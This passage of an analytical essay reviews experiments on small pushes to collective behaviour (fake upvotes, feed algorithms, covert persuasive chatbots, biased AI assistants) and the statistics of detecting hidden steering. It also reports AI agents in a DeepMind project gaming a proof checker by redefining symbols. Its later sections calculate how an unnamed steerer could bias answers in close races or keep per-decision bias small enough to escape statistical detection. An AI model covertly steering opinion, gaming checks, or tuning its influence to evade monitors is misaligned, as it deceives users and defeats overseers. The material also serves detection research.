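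| Site | Sample | Push | Average response without it | Average response with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter, where people fund projects | 200 new projects | A small donation | 1.11 donations | 2.49 donations |
| Epinions, a review site | 305 new reviews | A "very helpful" rating | 11.4 positive ratings | 14.9 positive ratings |
| Wikipedia | 521 highly active editors | An award | Fewer further awards | Noticeably more |
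| Change.org, a petition site | 200 new petitions | 12 signatures | 1.74 signatures | 2.32 signatures |

On Kickstarter, 70 percent of the projects that received the experimenters' donation attracted another donor, compared with 39 percent of the others. If the donation never deterred anyone, it brought another donor to about 31 in every 100 projects that received it. Another 39 would have attracted one anyway, and 30 attracted none despite the help. Finding one more donor is also much easier than raising all the money a project needs.

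Larger pushes added little in a further Kickstarter test. Of the projects given no help, 32 percent attracted a donor, compared with 74 percent of those given one donation and 87 percent of those given four. The difference between one donation and four could be due to chance. Help seems to matter most when a project has almost no support, like the extra download in the model of two equally good songs.

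On Change.org, a gap as large as the one in the table would occur by chance alone about 8 percent of the time. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore ran a more sensitive test in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior* (2016). They wrote 400 similar petitions about economic inequality and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from volunteers who supported it. Excluding signatures from people who signed more than one petition, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 for petitions that started with 5 to 0.81 for those that started with 59. The effect was statistically clear but very weak, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one new signature.

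The design of the second petition test partly explains this. The volunteers added too few signatures to put a petition on the site's list of popular ones, so they could influence only people who had already found the petition. The effect could be larger on a site that promotes whatever is doing well, or among friends who pass a petition on.

### Songs with a false ranking

False popularity can also fade. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, set up another online music market, with 12,207 participants. Once listeners had produced a ranking of 48 songs, the researchers reversed it, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the best songs gradually recovered, so the market did not settle into the reversed order. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

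A later article, *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, asks what happens once an inferior option gets ahead in this way. A simple calculation shows that the answer depends on how many people resist. Suppose a share s of newcomers copy the crowd, choosing each song with a probability equal to its displayed share of downloads, and the rest choose on merit. If N is the total number of downloads, including the false ones, then on average

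remaining distortion ∝ N^(−(1 − s))

If half the newcomers copy, the distortion halves by the time total downloads have quadrupled, but if nine in ten copy, downloads must grow about a thousandfold before it halves. A false lead in this model always fades, but it may last until after the decision the steerer cares about.

Reversing a whole ranking is a large push, because it changes what every visitor sees about nearly every song. The best songs recovered even after this, which is good evidence that quality limits what such an intervention can do. The false ranking persisted for most other songs, which suggests that someone trying to steer the outcome would do better to promote one of many acceptable options than an option people dislike.

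### Attempts on leaders' lives

Nobody can run experiments on who governs a country, but chance sometimes determines whether a leader survives an assassination attempt. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb meant to kill him exploded, because bad weather forced him to take a train instead of flying. Jones and Olken (2007), in *Hit or Miss?*, used such cases to estimate how much a leader's death changes. They searched newspapers for attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and found 298. In 251 of these, the attacker used the weapon, for example by firing a gun or setting off a bomb, and 59 leaders died.

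Jones and Olken compare assassination attempts that killed the leader with those that failed after the attacker used the weapon. Whether a bullet hits is largely luck, and the two groups of countries were similar beforehand in most respects the researchers checked. Comparing countries that had an attempt with countries that didn't would be misleading, because attempts are more common in wartime and under autocrats.

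When an autocrat died in an attack, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to change to democracy by the following year than when the autocrat survived. The difference was still visible ten years later but had mostly disappeared after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on a country's institutions. A leader's death seemed to intensify small conflicts and, on weaker evidence, to shorten large ones, but it had no detectable effect on whether new wars began.

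These are large effects from small accidents, but they overstate what an assassin can achieve, because about three-quarters of serious attacks fail. When Jones and Olken compared years with attacks to similar years without them, they estimated that a successful attack on an autocrat raised the chance of democracy by 13 points and a failed one lowered it by about 1. On average, an attack therefore adds

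0.25 × 13 − 0.75 × 1 ≈ 3 percentage points

On a second measure, how often later leaders took power lawfully, the average gain was about zero. These estimates are less certain than the main comparison, because attacks don't happen at random. But they illustrate how a person can change history without having much control over the direction of the change.

### False news in financial markets

Markets react to a single message much faster than governments do, and usually in a predictable direction. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press news agency's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index of US shares fell about 1 percent within roughly two minutes, then recovered within a few more minutes as the agency and the White House denied the story.

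A false headline on 7 April 2025 coincided with a much larger move in share prices. Prices had been falling for days because of new US tariffs. Then social media posts, soon repeated by major news outlets, reported that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in the tariffs. That morning, the S&P 500 index went from a loss of 4.7 percent to a gain of 3.4 percent. The White House called the report fake news, and the gain disappeared within minutes.

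Investors were desperate for news about tariffs, so the size of the second move fits the idea that a push has more effect when a system is highly sensitive. But some of the rebound might have happened anyway. The headline also seems to have begun as a garbled account of a television interview, so it may not have been an attempt to move prices. Two days later Trump did announce a 90-day pause, and the index rose by 9.5 percent in a day.

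Chaos isn't needed to explain either case. The message reached a great many traders and trading programs at once, and they reacted in the same direction. Its wide reach also made the effect short-lived, because anyone could check the story. A fraudster could profit from a brief price change by trading beforehand, but those trades would leave records. The 2013 message would not have helped someone who wanted prices to stay lower for a month.

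### A cheat that spreads among AI agents

A single example can also spread through a population of AI agents, as happened unplanned in a Google DeepMind project where 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how one agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproved statement became trivially true. The checking program accepted the result, and the platform automatically added it to a shared library where other agents looked for useful techniques. tbreak reports that within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

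The agents were copies of the same model, but 9 percent exploited the trick on a large scale, 5 percent were converted to it, 24 percent reported it and 62 percent never noticed it. One example was enough to corrupt the project's results, although most of the agents never adopted the trick.

Cheating is an easier way for an agent to get the score it is already pursuing, so an accepted cheat both sets an example and shows that the method works. The case doesn't show that a single example could lead agents to adopt whatever behaviour a steerer chose, especially one that didn't benefit them.

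### What an average leaves out

A randomized experiment with enough cases can establish a small average effect beyond reasonable doubt, even if that effect is little help in predicting any one case. Suppose an untouched comment gets three upvotes on average, a false upvote raises the average to 3.75, and people vote independently. If we compare one comment of each kind, the falsely upvoted one scores higher 54 percent of the time, lower 31 percent of the time, and the same the rest of the time. Real scores vary more than this, so the true odds are probably closer to even.

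The largest outcomes are the hardest to produce. On Reddit, most posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and posts given a false upvote were about 25 percent more likely to reach a score of at least 2,000. If one untouched post in 1,000 got that far, someone would need to cast about 4,000 false votes, each on a different post, to expect one extra success, and could not choose which post it would be. At that rate, each group of about 31,000 posts would contain only 30 to 40 such posts, so chance could easily account for the 25 percent difference.

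Someone who collected only the falsely upvoted posts that reached 2,000, as examples of what one vote can do, would be wrong about most of them. Even if the 25 percent figure is exact, about four in five of those posts would have reached 2,000 without the vote.

People often cite the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914 as the small event that started the First World War, and forget the many attacks that weren't followed by a war. The archduke was not a national leader, so he isn't in Jones and Olken's data, but they note that their results would suggest the war might have begun even if he had survived. Even if the murder did cause the war, it was not successful steering, because the assassins had not set out to start a world war.

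### Which of the pushes stayed hidden

The false votes were the most covert of these interventions, since users could not tell them from real ones. On Muchnik's site, however, the operators knew about the experiment. Glenski and Weninger voted through automated accounts and checked regularly that Reddit had not blocked them. They were confident that Reddit counted every vote, partly because their program did not favour any topic, community or author, whereas people who manipulate votes usually do. A steerer that voted consistently for one side would show that bias and so be harder to hide.

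Change.org's operators had agreed to the 2016 petition experiment and real people had signed, so an investigation would have found the signatures genuine even though their timing was artificial. The inverted music ranking fooled participants, but anyone with the original download records could have detected the change immediately.

The market hoaxes were public from the start, and people exposed them within minutes. A group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility for the 2013 message, and US prosecutors later charged three alleged members. In the DeepMind project, the agent that found the trick recorded it in its memory, and the fake proofs stayed in the library, where investigators could read them.

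A record of real events can include only the pushes that somebody noticed. Jones and Olken relied on newspaper reports, and two of the 59 killings they counted, those of Boris III of Bulgaria and Zia of Pakistan, may not have been assassinations. Any murder that everyone accepted as a natural death would be missing from their list. In a randomized experiment, the researchers know about every push, including those that failed and those that nobody else detected, but so far researchers have run such experiments only where little was at stake.

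## Experiments with small biases repeated across many people

Adding a false upvote did little for any one Reddit post, but across tens of thousands of posts it raised the average score by 11 percent. Someone who wants to change a total, and doesn't mind which cases change, can use an effect like this without forecasting any particular case.

### How a small tilt adds up

Suppose N people each choose between two candidates, and a steady influence raises everyone's chance of choosing candidate A by δ. On average, A gains δN votes. If people are otherwise evenly split and decide independently, chance typically moves A's total by only about ½√N, because an accident that pushes one voter toward A is usually offset by another that pushes someone else away. Therefore

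gain from the tilt / typical effect of chance = 2δ√N

A tilt of 0.5 percentage points among 10,000 voters adds 50 votes, and chance moves the total by the same amount. Among 10 million voters, the tilt adds 50,000 votes, while chance moves the total by about 1,600.

Whether 50,000 votes change the result depends on the margin. If all of them would otherwise have gone to the other candidate, the gap narrows by 100,000, so the tilt decides the election only if A would have lost by less than one percentage point. In a parliament with 100 districts of 100,000 voters each, the tilt shifts 500 votes per district. If the margins are spread evenly from a 30-point loss to a 30-point win, it changes the winner in one or two districts.

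A rival campaign can also offset the tilt. If it tilts voters 0.3 points the other way, A gets 20,000 extra votes instead of 50,000.

Some accidents, such as a scandal or bad economic news, move many voters in the same direction at once, so they don't cancel out however many people vote. Suppose such events make A's final share uncertain by 2 percentage points (one standard deviation), or 200,000 votes. The 0.5-point tilt then raises A's chance of winning an evenly matched race from 50 to about 60 percent. If A would otherwise be expected to get 48 percent of the vote, the chance rises from 16 to 23 percent. As with the storm, the effect depends on the size of the push relative to the uncertainty, and adding voters no longer improves that ratio. A persistent bias can therefore change the vote total reliably while only shifting the odds of who wins.

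### Switching a feed algorithm on and off

In 2023 the social media platform X, formerly Twitter, let its users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed added posts from other accounts and ranked all the posts. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

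About 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of political attitudes than those who didn't, a shift that would take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. For example, 25.2 percent of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 percent of those who didn't. But party loyalties did not change, nor did affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel about their own party than about the other one.

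The remaining participants, about 3,760, had been using the algorithmic feed. Switching it off had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

To find out why, Gauthier and colleagues asked some participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one, while posts from news organizations made up 11.3 and 26.7 percent, respectively. People who switched to the algorithmic feed also began following more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained about 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts. Someone who later switched the algorithm off would therefore still see many posts from accounts they had followed while using it.

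This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared two groups who had already chosen different feeds, rather than switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. Adjusting for age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the difference between the groups, though people who choose a chronological feed may also differ in personality. The effect seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure.

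The experiment also does not show that anyone at X chose the direction. The algorithm favoured posts that attracted many reactions, with nearly five times as many likes on average, and an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues came closer to steering in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they used a language model to find posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility in the feeds of 1,256 X users, and moved those posts up or down. This reranking changed affective polarization, which X's own algorithm had not done.

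### Why Meta's experiments found nothing

Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election seem to contradict the result from X. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), researchers working with Meta, which owns both platforms, moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, related experiments that reduced reshared posts, or posts from people with similar politics, did not change attitudes either.

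Gauthier and colleagues point out that the feed experiment only tested switching an algorithm off, and that doing so had no effect on X either. If an algorithm has already influenced which accounts people follow, researchers can't measure its earlier effects by switching it off.

The platforms may also differ. If Facebook's algorithm showed some people more liberal posts and others more conservative ones, its effects could largely cancel out on average, as random influences do. The Meta results therefore don't refute those from X, which in turn don't show that Meta's algorithms had a hidden political effect. Testing for one would require switching the algorithm on for people who had never used it.

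### A chatbot that argues without saying so

A biased feed selects which of other people's posts a user sees, whereas a chatbot can write the arguments itself. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the last used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

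The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the covert argument shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. Since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an open argument, the researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy.

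A shift of one percentage point is small for one person but would be 100,000 people out of 10 million. A steerer might achieve less, because the chatbot argued against whatever each person believed and so pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. A steerer would want to push everyone the same way, and if half of them already agreed, the average shift might be only about 0.5 points. That would match the 50,000 votes in the earlier example, but only if every voter used the chatbot and changed their vote along with their view of the policy. The estimate is also uncertain. With three groups of equal size, a simple comparison would have a random error of about 0.04 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect, although adjusting for people's earlier views can reduce this error.

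The gap between covert and open persuasion may partly reflect how rarely the topic came up, but subtlety also seems to weaken an argument. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), chatbots tried to get shoppers to choose sponsored products. When the researchers labelled these products and warned participants about the promotion, 55.5 percent chose one, compared with 40.7 percent when they instead told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent.

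A steerer can argue openly without disclosing its purpose, and keeping the purpose hidden probably makes it more persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues in which telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, while a simple label did little. The most effective hidden persuader may therefore be one that argues openly and at length but doesn't reveal that someone instructed it to. Its arguments would be easy to find in a record of its conversations.

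### Slanted summaries and suggested sentences

A chatbot can also influence opinion without arguing for anything. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,912 Americans, who read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of student protests in 1968 for better representation of minorities in university teaching. Some read summaries from Wikipedia, while others read factually accurate ones written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as strikes, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

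| Summary | Average opinion |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o, no political slant requested | 3.57 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant requested | 3.67 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant requested | 3.36 |

The unrequested slant had an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, about half that of the deliberate liberal slant. However, Shu and colleagues found no detectable effect of the unrequested slant when they analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. If the effect is absent from every group, it can't be present in the whole sample unless the two conditions happened to contain different proportions of each group. The evidence for the deliberate liberal slant is much better, since it moved all three groups by a similar amount. The conservative slant had a clear effect only on people who were already conservative.

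In Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant whose suggestions consistently favoured one answer. The suggestions affected both the opinions in their posts, as judged by 500 other people, and the opinions they reported in a survey afterward.

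Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a March 2026 study in *Science Advances* that extended this to more divisive questions, covering standardized testing, the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be allowed to vote. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, says that few people realize the AI is pushing them to think in a certain way.

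*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People writing alone search their memory for ideas, but people writing with an assistant tend to evaluate and develop the ideas it offers. The suggestion arrives before the writer has thought of an alternative, so the steerer doesn't have to change an opinion the writer already holds. The finished text may also influence its readers, who can't tell which ideas came from the assistant.

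### Decisions on which people have no firm view

Political opinions may be a poorer target for this kind of bias than technical choices, since many people hold firm political opinions and hear about politics from many sources. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of four steps, the specialist had to choose between two defensible methods, and the agent made the best honest case for whichever one a coin flip had selected.

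The specialists followed the agent 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if it had no influence. The coin flip therefore changed the chance of choosing a given method by 72 percentage points. From the four coin flips alone, the researchers could predict 82 percent of the final recommendations, compared with 61 percent by always guessing the more common one. When the specialists explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments but only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

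The experiment was small, and the specialists might have resisted more on a project of their own. When the agent directly favoured one final recommendation, the effect was only 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the effect of favouring a method was far larger than the 1-point political shift. A steerer with access to the assistants that analysts use could get much more from slightly favouring one method than from covert political arguments, and could do so without giving false advice. It would need to know which method leads to the recommendation it wants.

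Household advice is another example. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans, some of whom talked to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their own budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how participants' inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending. Spending less may be sensible for each household, but if millions follow similar advice, total spending could fall noticeably. Such a bias can arise without anyone steering, because copies of the same model tend to give similar answers, so their errors don't cancel as independent advisers' errors would.

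### How long persuasion lasts

A shift in opinion helps someone steer a decision only if it lasts until the decision is made or they keep renewing it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with champion debaters, professional canvassers and other people in almost 19,000 conversations, and the AI was more persuasive than every group. They asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later (median ten months).

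| | Right after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, not detectable |

The points are on a 100-point scale of agreement. In a separate test, AI also raised more money for charity than the canvassers did, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

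Most of the change in opinion seems to fade quite quickly. If the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 to 1.9 points over ten months by the same proportion each month, 83 percent of it would have been left after the first month. But in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier set of experiments with GPT-4o, only 36 to 42 percent was left after a month. The seventh or so that remained after ten months may therefore be quite durable.

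This matters for the idea that small biases build up with use. In AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias*, Daniel Karell, the senior author of the study of historical summaries, suggests that the modest effects "could compound" if someone often asks chatbots for facts. Suppose each contact shifts opinion by a, and a share r of the existing shift survives until the next contact. The total then levels off at

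a / (1 − r)

If 40 percent of an effect survives a month and the contacts are monthly, the total never exceeds 1.7 times the effect of one contact. With daily contacts and the same rate of forgetting, r is about 0.97 and the limit is about 33 times the effect of one contact. A slant that shifts opinion by 0.1 points a day would then level off at 3.3 points, with more than four-fifths of that shift appearing within eight weeks. The covert chatbot shifted opinion by about 1 point in eight weeks, although its topic may not have come up every day. The part of the effect that lasts could still build up over years, which an experiment of a few weeks can't rule out.

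The accounts that X users began to follow have a different kind of lasting effect. A user who forgets one post will see others from the same account, so the influence continues without further intervention. A bias that changes a subscription, a default setting or a standard procedure may therefore outlast one that changes only an opinion.

### The missing effects outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no sign of AI persuasion affecting real elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90 percent of this, yet Democrats outperformed their polls by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7 percent replied. The first five covert influence operations that OpenAI reported, which used ChatGPT, also failed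 to reach real audiences.

The reply rate is the best of this evidence because it shows where persuasion fails. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and experiments that pay people to take part mostly test acceptance. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), about one in 25 American participants changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot. If a campaign texted 10 million voters, 1.7 percent replied and one in 25 of those switched, it would gain 6,800 votes. Even this figure assumes that everyone who replied had a conversation as engaging as those in the experiment, and that those who switched didn't change their minds again before voting.

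The election results are much weaker evidence. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and most advertisements aren't conversations. A four-point polling error would also hide a half-point effect. OpenAI can report only the influence operations it has found.

Chen, Kalla and Le's *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that recent models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in survey experiments with 19,145 people. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a short conversation with an AI made British participants 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Opinions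 changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. A steerer might therefore win votes by getting existing supporters to turn out, and a study that measured only opinions would miss this effect.

But these participants were paid too, and the researchers accept that getting people's attention may be the main obstacle. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise expects turning persuasive ability into real influence to be harder.

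A widely used assistant or feed already has people's attention. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations, so the missing effects are mostly evidence about outsiders who send messages to strangers. The experiments on X and with the covert chatbot are better evidence about a steerer inside the system. They suggest shifts of about 1 to 7 percentage points on particular questions over seven or eight weeks, with no detectable change in party loyalty on X.

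### Comparing the two routes

| | Single timed push | Persistent small bias |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | The system's present state, how it will develop and which push leads to the goal | The average direction in which people respond, which the steerer can measure by experiment |
| Reliability | Low unless the push is larger than the steerer's uncertainty | High for a total over many decisions, lower for an event that also depends on shocks affecting everyone |
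| Reversibility | The steerer can't take it back, and its effect may vanish or be permanent | The steerer can stop or change direction, and most of the shift in opinion fades within months, but new habits and subscriptions may remain |
| Outcomes within reach | In principle a particular event, if the system is simple and well understood | Totals and averages, and a particular event only if it would have been close anyway |

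A steerer can also combine the routes by applying a bias only where the outcome is sensitive. In the parliament of 100 districts, about 20 would have margins of less than 6 points. Even if pre-election polls typically missed the margin by 4 points, a steerer that biased its answers only in districts where polls showed a margin of less than 6 points would win most of the seats that the bias could change. It would need to forecast which races will be close, but not how each voter will decide, and about four-fifths of the population would receive unbiased answers.

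## How large a hidden effect can be before statistics reveal it

A persistent small bias changes totals that other people can usually examine in records. An observer who examines them may conclude that someone is steering when nobody is (a false alarm) or fail to notice someone who is (a missed detection). A stricter standard of evidence reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, and only more or better data can reduce both.

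Statisticians usually fix the false-alarm rate first, often at 5 percent, and call it the significance level. They then calculate the test's power, which is how often it detects a real effect. A test with 80 percent power misses one real effect in five. The 5 and 80 percent figures are conventions, and an observer looking for something dangerous might accept more false alarms to miss fewer real effects.

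### When two situations look almost the same

Suppose people answer yes to some question 50 percent of the time without steering and 50.5 percent of the time with it. An observer who knows both figures can keep score. A yes is 1.01 times as likely with steering as without, so it counts slightly in favour of steering, and a no counts slightly against. If the observer adds up the logarithms of these ratios and someone really is steering, the score rises on average by

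D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = 0.505 ln(1.01) + 0.495 ln(0.99) ≈ 0.00005

per answer. P(x) is the probability of answer x with steering, and Q(x) is its probability without. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish two situations. It is zero only if the two are identical. For independent answers the divergences add up, so D is 0.005 for 100 answers and 0.5 for 10,000.

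Pinsker's inequality converts D into a limit on probabilities. For any event A that the data record,

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(D/2)

With 100 answers, the two probabilities can differ by at most about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 answers by at most about 50.

A can be the event that a test raises an alarm. If D is small, every possible test raises alarms almost as often without steering as with it. A can also be the outcome the steerer wants, such as a majority of yeses. So if steering is nearly undetectable in the data, it can't make any outcome recorded there much more likely. This limit doesn't apply to outcomes missing from the data. An observer who records people's answers but not their later purchases could miss a large effect on purchases.

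*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook on learning by trial and error, uses this argument to show how many tosses it takes to tell a slightly biased coin from a fair one. The number grows with the inverse square of the bias, so halving the bias quadruples the tosses needed. The proof covers every decision rule, so no algorithm can avoid this growth.

An election with 10,000 voters shows how closely steering and detection are linked. Suppose an observer knows that, without intervention, each voter has exactly a 50 percent chance of choosing either candidate. The observer raises an alarm if either candidate gets at least 98 votes more than half, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time.

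| Tilt per voter | Average extra votes for candidate A | Chance that A wins | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 0.2 points | 20 | 66% | 7% |
| 0.5 points | 50 | 84% | 17% |
| 1 point | 100 | 98% | 52% |
| 1.5 points | 150 | 99.9% | 85% |

A steerer can considerably improve A's chances in one election with little risk of raising an alarm, but making A's victory nearly certain carries a large risk. Repeating the tilt also makes it easier to detect. If the steerer applies the 0.5-point tilt in ten such elections, always for the same party, a test on the combined votes raises an alarm 89 percent of the time.

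### How many people a test needs

Observers rarely know the baseline exactly, but they may be able to compare the exposed group with a randomized holdout. If each group has n people and about half of them say yes, chance typically makes the two percentages differ by √(1/(2n)). To detect a real difference δ with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level, δ has to be 2.8 times as large as this, so

n = 2.8² / (2δ²)

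Detecting a shift from 50 to 50.5 percent (δ = 0.005) would take about 157,000 people per group (n). A shift to 51 percent would take about 39,000.

If the exposed population is far larger than the holdout, nearly all the random error comes from the holdout. With one million people in the holdout, that error is typically 0.05 percentage points, so the comparison reveals shifts of about 0.14 points, a seventh of the one-point effect in the covert chatbot experiment.

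A change of a given size is easier to detect when the outcome is rare. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), another textbook, shows that when a probability is close to zero, the exact divergence gives much tighter limits than Pinsker's simplified version. A rise from 1 to 1.5 percent is also a shift of half a percentage point, but detecting it takes only about 7,700 people per group.

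The observer may not know which outcome the steerer cares about. An observer who tests 1,000 outcomes at the 5 percent level should expect about 50 false alarms even if nobody is steering. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5 percent, the observer can test each outcome at the 0.005 percent level. This raises the number of people needed to detect the half-point shift only about threefold, to 480,000 per group. An observer with access to a large platform's records can therefore search widely, provided that the relevant outcome is on the list.

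### The square-root rule

Now suppose the observer knows the baseline exactly, as in the election example, and watches n independent decisions. The test reaches 80 percent power when the nδ yeses that a tilt adds are 2.8 times the typical effect of chance, ½√n:

nδ = 2.8 × ½√n = 1.4√n

The largest total shift likely to stay hidden therefore grows only with the square root of the number of decisions. It is about 140 among 10,000 decisions and 14,000 among 100 million. As a share of all decisions, it falls from 1.4 percent to 0.014 percent.

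Pinsker's inequality shows that much smaller total shifts stay hidden. If the total shift over n decisions is 0.1√n, steering raises any test's alarm rate by at most about 10 percentage points, however large n is. To stay within this limit, an actor must bias each decision less as n grows. An actor that keeps the same bias per decision while gaining users will eventually become detectable to anyone with this baseline and these records.

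### When the baseline is uncertain

The rule depends heavily on knowing the baseline. Suppose the observer estimates it from past records and is typically wrong by 0.1 percentage points. More decisions reduce the effect of chance but not this error, which becomes the larger of the two beyond about 250,000 decisions. The smallest shift that the test can reliably detect therefore never falls below 0.28 points, and the hidden total now grows in proportion to n. Among 100 million decisions, it can reach 280,000, compared with 14,000 when the baseline is known exactly.

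Radio engineers have the same problem when they look for a weak signal in noise. Tandra and Sahai (2008), in *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, describe a limit below which a detector can't work reliably, no matter how long it listens, because the engineers don't know the noise exactly. *BCI-Walls* (2022) applies the idea to detecting consciously controlled signals in recordings of brain activity. If the noise power could be up to ρ times higher or lower than its nominal value, the limit is

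signal power / nominal noise power = ρ − 1/ρ

Below this ratio, a signal combined with the weakest possible noise has no more power than the strongest possible noise alone. If the noise level is uncertain by 5 percent, ρ is 1.05, and a signal with less than about a tenth of the noise power can stay hidden indefinitely.

A randomized holdout solves much of this problem because it measures the baseline at the same time and under the same conditions. Events that affect everyone, such as bad economic news, reach both groups and largely cancel out. But the holdout has to grow with the population. If it stays at one million while the exposed population grows from 100 million to a billion, the hidden total can grow from 140,000 to 1.4 million. If the holdout stays at 1 percent of the population, the hidden total can again grow only with the square root of the population, although it can be about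 ten times as large as with a perfectly known baseline.

Events that nobody can foresee create uncertainty for the steerer as well as the observer. The shared shocks of 2 percentage points that limited a 0.5-point tilt to a 60 percent chance of victory would also limit the chance of an alarm to about 6 percent. The steerer gains much more from uncertainty that affects only the observer, such as missing records of past votes.

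### One push and one outcome

A single timed push produces only one outcome, so an observer has no similar cases to combine with it. Suppose the observer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that someone is steering a particular event, and the event had a 50% chance of happening without steering. Even if steering guaranteed the event, seeing it happen would only double the odds that someone steered it, to about one in 500.

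A surprising result provides more evidence. If it had only a 1 percent chance of happening naturally, the odds that someone steered it could rise to about one in ten. But the observer would have to name the result beforehand and know that 1 percent was the right figure. So many things happen in the world that some improbable ones occur every day, and people can easily invent a motive for them afterward.

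Chaos lets a tiny push have a large effect without contradicting Pinsker's inequality, because the large effect is absent from the data collected soon after the push. Those early observations of the atmosphere may be almost the same as they would have been without the push. By the time the observations would differ greatly, a forecast may no longer be accurate enough to serve as a baseline.

The evidence therefore has to come from the push itself. An observer may have measured the system just before and after, or may find equipment, messages or a witness. If measurements are the only evidence and the push is as large as their typical error, a test at the 5 percent level detects it only 17 percent of the time. To be detected 80 percent of the time, the push has to be 2.8 times the error. A witness or a written instruction could establish that the push happened even if it was far too small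 to measure.

### Invisible pushes and missing switches

For one of Miyoshi and Sun's pushes of 0.05 to the Lorenz system, with a typical reading error of 1.4, the divergence between a reading with the push and a reading without it is

D = ½ (0.05/1.41)² ≈ 0.0006

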